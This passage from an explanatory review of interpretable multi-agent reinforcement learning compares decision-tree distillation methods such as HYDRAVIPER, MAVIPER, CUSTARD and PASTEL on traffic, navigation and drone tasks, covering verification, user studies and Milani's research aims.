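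It's also unclear whether IVIPER or MAVIPER performs better in traffic. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison at six combinations of training and validation budgets. In Ingolstadt, MAVIPER had longer queues than IVIPER at the full budget but shorter ones at the lowest budget (23.3 against 27.2). In Cologne, IVIPER's queues were shorter with 100 validation rollouts than with 1,000, probably because of noise. HYDRAVIPER led more consistently, with the shortest average queues in 11 of the 12 traffic comparisons. In the twelfth, it trailed IVIPER by 0.2.

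The budget comparisons also show how HYDRAVIPER performs with fewer rollouts. In cooperative navigation, cutting both budgets raised MAVIPER's penalty from 144.4 to 153.7 but left HYDRAVIPER's almost unchanged. In physical deception, HYDRAVIPER lost some reward at the low budget, and MAVIPER's average was slightly higher (7.4 against 7.1), though the intervals overlap widely. Chen and colleagues write that HYDRAVIPER substantially beat the Ingolstadt expert at every budget, but the intervals also overlap at the lowest one.

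Plain imitation did much worse than in 2022. At the full budget, its penalty in cooperative navigation was 221, and its queues were about seven times the expert's, at 138 in Cologne and 169 in Ingolstadt. Traffic is hard for a tree trained without examples of the results of its own mistakes, because a rollout has 125 steps, five times as many as in the games, and cars left waiting by one bad decision are still waiting when the tree makes the next one.

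Much of HYDRAVIPER's success seems to come from its team weight. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with IVIPER's weights, the trees did worse in cooperative navigation and Cologne at both the high and low budgets, although the gap was smaller in Cologne. The rules for allocating rollouts mainly made the results more stable. Either rule alone usually helped, but in cooperative navigation at the low budget, using only one made performance worse.

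The runtimes may overstate HYDRAVIPER's speed advantage over IVIPER, which can train its agents in parallel. If the timed version trained them one after another, seven parallel processes could cut IVIPER's Ingolstadt runtime to roughly 10,800 seconds, close to HYDRAVIPER's 11,264. HYDRAVIPER would still have shorter queues on average, and IVIPER would need seven times the hardware.

### Clusters, depth and larger teams

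Dividing the seven Ingolstadt agents into two clusters cut HYDRAVIPER's runtime by up to 47%, to about 6,000 seconds, because it had far fewer joint actions to check. Chen and colleagues tried clusters based on the road network and clusters based on how much the agents affect each other's Q-values, and all performed about as well as the undivided team. The best average performance came from combining Q-values with METIS, a graph-partitioning algorithm, which grouped some intersections that aren't neighbors. Replacing METIS with k-means, a clustering method that doesn't force the groups to be of similar size, sometimes left one agent alone and the other six together, and cut the runtime by only about a quarter. Random clusters were almost as fast as the best ones, but their performance varied widely between runs.

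These savings depend on the amount of data to weight. When Chen and colleagues used the low budget in an earlier version of the experiment, clustering cut the runtime by only 20%.

At the low budget, trees of depth 4 beat those of depths 2 and 3 in cooperative navigation, where an agent has to consider both the targets and its teammates. They also slightly beat trees of depth 5 in all four environments. Chen and colleagues suspect that the low budget provides too little data to coordinate deeper trees. If so, the best depth could be greater with more rollouts.

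A tree needs far more depth to reproduce an expert closely. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* measured how often trees chose the same action as neural policies for five drones that capture targets together. Agreement was 91% at depth 10, 98% at depth 15 and barely higher at depth 20. Without hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement at depth 15 was only 78%. The 2% of actions on which the trees still differed mattered for teamwork. The estimated chance of capturing every target in time was 44% with the trees and 48% with the networks, and two thirds of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas, where each drone had at least three others within communication range. Shallow trees can score well in Chen and colleagues' tests because they can perform well without matching the expert everywhere.

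None of these experiments went beyond seven agents. Chen and colleagues believe Ingolstadt has the largest coordinated team on which anyone has tested interpretable MARL. Real road networks are much larger, and researchers have used MPLight, the neural expert in these traffic tests, to control 2,510 traffic lights in a single simulation.

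## Making trees that people can read and use

The scores measure how well the trees perform, not whether people can understand them. So far, most of what is known about reading these trees comes from the researchers who made them.

To find out why MAVIPER's defenders split up and IVIPER's didn't, Milani and colleagues measured how much each observed feature contributed to the choices of their depth-4 trees, averaged over five training runs. MAVIPER's first defender relied mostly on the position of one target and its second defender on the position of the other. IVIPER's defenders both focused on the true target, which the researchers say also makes that target easier for an adversary to identify. The diagnosis is useful, but they made it without following the trees' branches, using summary statistics that a program could also compute for a tree with thousands of tests.

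Chen and colleagues printed a whole HYDRAVIPER tree, which controls one of the seven Ingolstadt intersections. It has ten tests and eleven leaves. Each test compares a cutoff with the number of cars waiting to make a particular movement, and each leaf selects a signal phase. The first test checks whether at least two cars are waiting to turn left from the westbound side street. If so, the tree coordinates the traffic turning out of the side street; otherwise, it coordinates north-south traffic on the main road. Four of the ten tests check the same left-turn queue, with different cutoffs.

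A traffic engineer could probably follow this tree, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Understanding the whole team is harder, because seven trees of depth 4 can have up to 105 tests in total, and no single tree shows whether the choices at neighboring intersections work well together.

### Evidence from human readers

Neither team tested its trees on human readers. Milani and colleagues relied on the general view that small trees are interpretable. Chen and colleagues used performance and computing time as proxies for practical usefulness, but did not measure how well people understand the trees. They acknowledge that user studies "would be necessary" to find out whether the trees help the people who would work with them.

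As evidence that shallow trees are easier to understand, they cite *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019), which includes an online study with 15 participants. Each participant received three policies for balancing the cart-pole: a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network. A decision list is a tree in which one answer to each test leads straight to an action. Silva and colleagues simplified the network so that people could do the arithmetic, removing its activation functions and reducing each weight to one of two values. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five sample states, then rated how understandable and usable it was.

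Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with both. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

This is good evidence that people prefer tracing a small tree to calculating a network's output by hand. But Silva and colleagues' results cover only ratings and times, not how often the participants predicted the right action. The participants also traced only single decisions of one agent that observes four numbers. Someone could do this well and still fail to notice a flaw in the policy or foresee what two such agents would do together.

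### Checking by machine

A tree can be far too large to read and still be useful for verification. Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal showed this in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* with the depth-15 drone trees, which have about 1,800 internal nodes each. They translated the trees into models for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of specified events, and wrote 18 requirements, such as a collision risk of at most 1%. The five-drone team met 16 of them, including all five safety requirements, with a calculated collision risk of 0.3%. The whole process took 52 minutes.

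These results are not strict guarantees, because Farooq and Iqbal used PRISM to examine the drones in pairs and estimated the behavior of the other drones from recorded runs. The results also apply to the trees and not directly to the neural networks, although the networks had a similar collision rate of 0.2% in simulations.

For human auditors, Farooq and Iqbal propose extracting pieces of 8 to 15 nodes from a tree by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. A person could read such a piece, but would have to trust that the extraction had found all the dangerous paths. Machine checking covers only the requirements someone thought to write down. An engineer reading a small traffic tree might notice that it never checks a certain queue, even if no requirement mentions that queue.

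### Training a tree directly

Imitation tends to produce large trees when the expert's behavior is complex. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* presents an alternative, CUSTARD, which learns a tree by reinforcement learning without an expert to copy.

Silva and colleagues' trees also learned without an expert. During training, each test blended its two branches, which made gradient-based learning possible. The researchers then converted the blends into ordinary yes-or-no tests. This conversion barely lowered performance on the cart-pole task, but in a lunar-landing game the average score fell from 97.9 to −88. CUSTARD needs no conversion because its policy is a proper decision tree throughout training.

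It achieves this by enlarging the decision problem. Besides the ordinary actions, the agent can take test actions, which compare one feature with a cutoff. Its policy doesn't receive the features themselves, only a lower and an upper bound for each. Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and its current value is 0.3:

1. The bounds start at 0 and 1.
2. The agent tests whether the value is at most 0.5. It is, so the upper bound drops to 0.5.
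3. The agent tests whether the value is at most 0.25. It isn't, so the lower bound rises to 0.25.
4. The agent takes an ordinary action, such as pushing the cart left. The environment advances one step and the bounds reset to 0 and 1.

The agent can't tell apart values between 0.25 and 0.5, so it has to act the same way for all of them. Its policy is therefore a decision tree, even when a neural network computes it. To write the tree out, a program feeds the network the starting bounds, follows both possible results of the test the network selects, and continues until every branch ends in an ordinary action. A small penalty for each test discourages unnecessary branches.

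Resetting the bounds makes learning difficult because the policy receives the same input after every ordinary action, whether the new state is good or bad. CUSTARD solves this problem with a second Q-function that receives the actual feature values. This function is used only during training, much like the centralized critics in MARL.

The main advantage over imitation is that the agent learns within the limits of a small tree. One experiment used PotholeWorld, a simulated three-lane road. The first lane is safe but gives 10% less reward than the other two, which have potholes. A shallow tree has too few tests to dodge the potholes. CUSTARD's shallow trees used the safe lane, while VIPER's were trained to imitate an expert that dodged potholes and got less reward. In a task about producing items in the right order, CUSTARD's trees had an average depth of about 4 and VIPER's about 6, with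 nearly equal rewards.

CUSTARD's trees weren't always smaller than VIPER's. On PotholeWorld, the best version of CUSTARD earned 49.2 out of a possible 50 with an average depth of 9.7, while VIPER earned 46.3 with an average depth of 6.0 or 9.2, depending on the expert. That version of CUSTARD learned with a nearest-neighbor method instead of a neural network, and the researchers also used it for the comparison at fixed depths. The two neural versions earned 46.9 and 45.4. The one that earned 45.4 had an average depth of 1, which suggests that it mostly stayed in the safe lane, worth about 45.

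When they developed MAVIPER, Milani and colleagues argued that CUSTARD was a poor fit for teams because it further complicates a learning problem already complicated by the presence of other agents. They didn't test this, but the objection is plausible. Each agent in their predator-prey game observes 22 or 24 numbers. CUSTARD would add two bounds and at least one test action for each number, and an agent with a depth-6 tree might take six tests before every move.

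Later work found that the enlarged problem can be hard even with a single agent. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) tested CUSTARD on five tiny classification tasks, each with 16 data points that a depth-2 tree could classify perfectly. Neither of the two neural versions consistently found the best tree, but an exact version, which used tables instead of networks and calculated every update precisely, always did. Using a neural network again for either the policy or the Q-function made the results worse. The idea behind CUSTARD therefore seems sound but hard to carry out with neural networks.

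These were not control tasks, and their rewards also differed from the original ones. Kohler and colleagues gave half a point for each test and one point for a correct answer, whereas CUSTARD normally penalizes tests. An agent that never stopped testing would earn 0.5 points per step, not far below the best tree's 0.67. This may have made the tasks harder for the neural versions, though the exact version worked with the same rewards. Kohler and colleagues found a simpler formulation that works for classification, but they describe a provably reliable method for sequential decisions as an open question.

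### Fitting trees to a person's preferences

CUSTARD rewards trees for performing well with few tests, but a user may care about other properties too. A doctor might want a tree that always checks a certain symptom, for example. In 2025, Milani, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, introduced PASTEL, a single-agent method that learns what a user wants by asking them to choose between pairs of trees:

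1. Train a neural expert and run VIPER with various depth limits, keeping the trees from every round.
2. Make three different guesses about how much weight the user gives to each property of a tree.
3. Set aside any tree that is no better than another on any property and worse on at least one.
4. Show the user two of the remaining trees and ask which is better. PASTEL picks the pair for which the two possible answers would change its guesses in the most different ways.
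5. Update all three guesses.
6. For each guess, evolve new trees from the original ones. Trees that score well under the guess are more likely to become parents. Pairs of parents swap branches, and random changes replace a test, rebuild a branch or cut it off.
7. Return to step 3. After the last question, the three guesses vote on the final tree.

Milani and colleagues described each tree by four properties: its reward, its depth, its number of leaves, and whether it used a particular feature (on the cart-pole) or a particular action (in PotholeWorld). A tree's score is the weighted sum of these properties, θ·f, where f lists the properties and θ the weights. When the user compares trees with properties f and f′, the update is

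θ ← θ + α (o − σ(θ·(f − f′))) (f − f′)

Here o is 1 if the user picks the first tree and 0 otherwise, α is the learning rate, and σ converts the difference in scores into a predicted probability that the user picks the first tree.

In an invented example, tree A has a reward of 0.9 and a depth of 0.6, and tree B has a reward of 0.8 and a depth of 0.2, with both properties scaled from 0 to 1. A guess at the user's preferences that gives reward a weight of 0.5 and depth a weight of 0 slightly favors A. If the user picks B and α is 1, the weights become about 0.45 and −0.20. Greater depth now lowers a tree's score, and B ranks first.

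All the users in the experiments were simulated, with fixed weights and some randomness in their answers. After 20 questions on the cart-pole and 40 in PotholeWorld, PASTEL's trees suited them better than two alternatives did. One was VIPER, which picks the tree with the highest reward. The other kept a current favorite and repeatedly compared it with a random challenger. Milani and colleagues also tested PASTEL with parts removed or changed:

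| Version | PotholeWorld | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| No new trees, only the original ones | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All questions first, then evolution | 0.716 | 0.986 |
| Inferior trees not set aside | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Random pairs | 0.971 | 0.988 |

These alignment scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the score of the best tree that the evolutionary algorithm finds when it knows the user's true weights. A score near 1 therefore means that PASTEL lost little by having to learn the weights, but a better tree could still exist.

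Choosing pairs carefully made almost no difference. Evolving new trees helped in both environments, but in PotholeWorld the timing mattered more. Milani and colleagues explain that the original trees there were poor, so PASTEL learned little about the user's preferences from questions about them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version that never evolved trees learned from the same poor set and still scored 0.935. Evolution probably also amplifies errors in the guessed weights, since it can produce extreme trees that score well only because the weights are wrong. Choosing among the original trees limits the effect of those errors.

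The simulated users were also unusual. Milani and colleagues used 35 sets of weights per environment, in steps of a quarter, and there are 35 ways to divide such weights among four properties. If each division appears once, 15 of the 35 users gave no weight to reward. For those users, a high alignment score does not measure how well the tree performs, and VIPER's trees could suit them only by chance.

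PASTEL also did better than both alternatives at three noise levels, but it's unclear which level was the noisiest. Milani and colleagues set a parameter β to 10 for "easy", 30 for "medium" and 50 for "hard". In their formula, a higher β makes the user's answers more consistent, so "hard" would be the least noisy level. If one tree scores 0.1 higher than another, the user picks it 73% of the time at β = 10 and 99% of the time at β = 50.

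Real users' preferences may change over time, and they may not follow a weighted sum. Someone might not care whether a tree has depth 2 or 3 but refuse to read one of depth 8. PASTEL could represent this with an extra property such as "depth at most 4", but a designer would have to think of it in advance. Milani and colleagues chose not to involve real users, partly because they worry that researchers burden people with studies of little benefit. They also warn that interpretable tools can give users a "false impression of understanding", a problem that can't be detected with simulated users.

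### Milani's wider aims

Trees are only one part of Milani's work on understandable agents. A 2024 survey with Topin, Veloso and Fang, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compares methods across the field. LICORICE, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, uses human-labeled concepts instead of trees.

In a profile published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Milani writes that people must remain able to understand and audit AI systems as they grow more complex. The profile uses BASALT, rather than decision trees, as its main research example. BASALT is a competition and dataset for training Minecraft agents from human demonstrations and feedback. The abstract for Milani's 2026 talk at NYU Courant groups these interests under "human-centered reinforcement learning". It covers algorithms for transparent policies,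 then a mental health project in which human-centered design helped define an agent's objectives, and finally a benchmark for learning complex tasks from human feedback.
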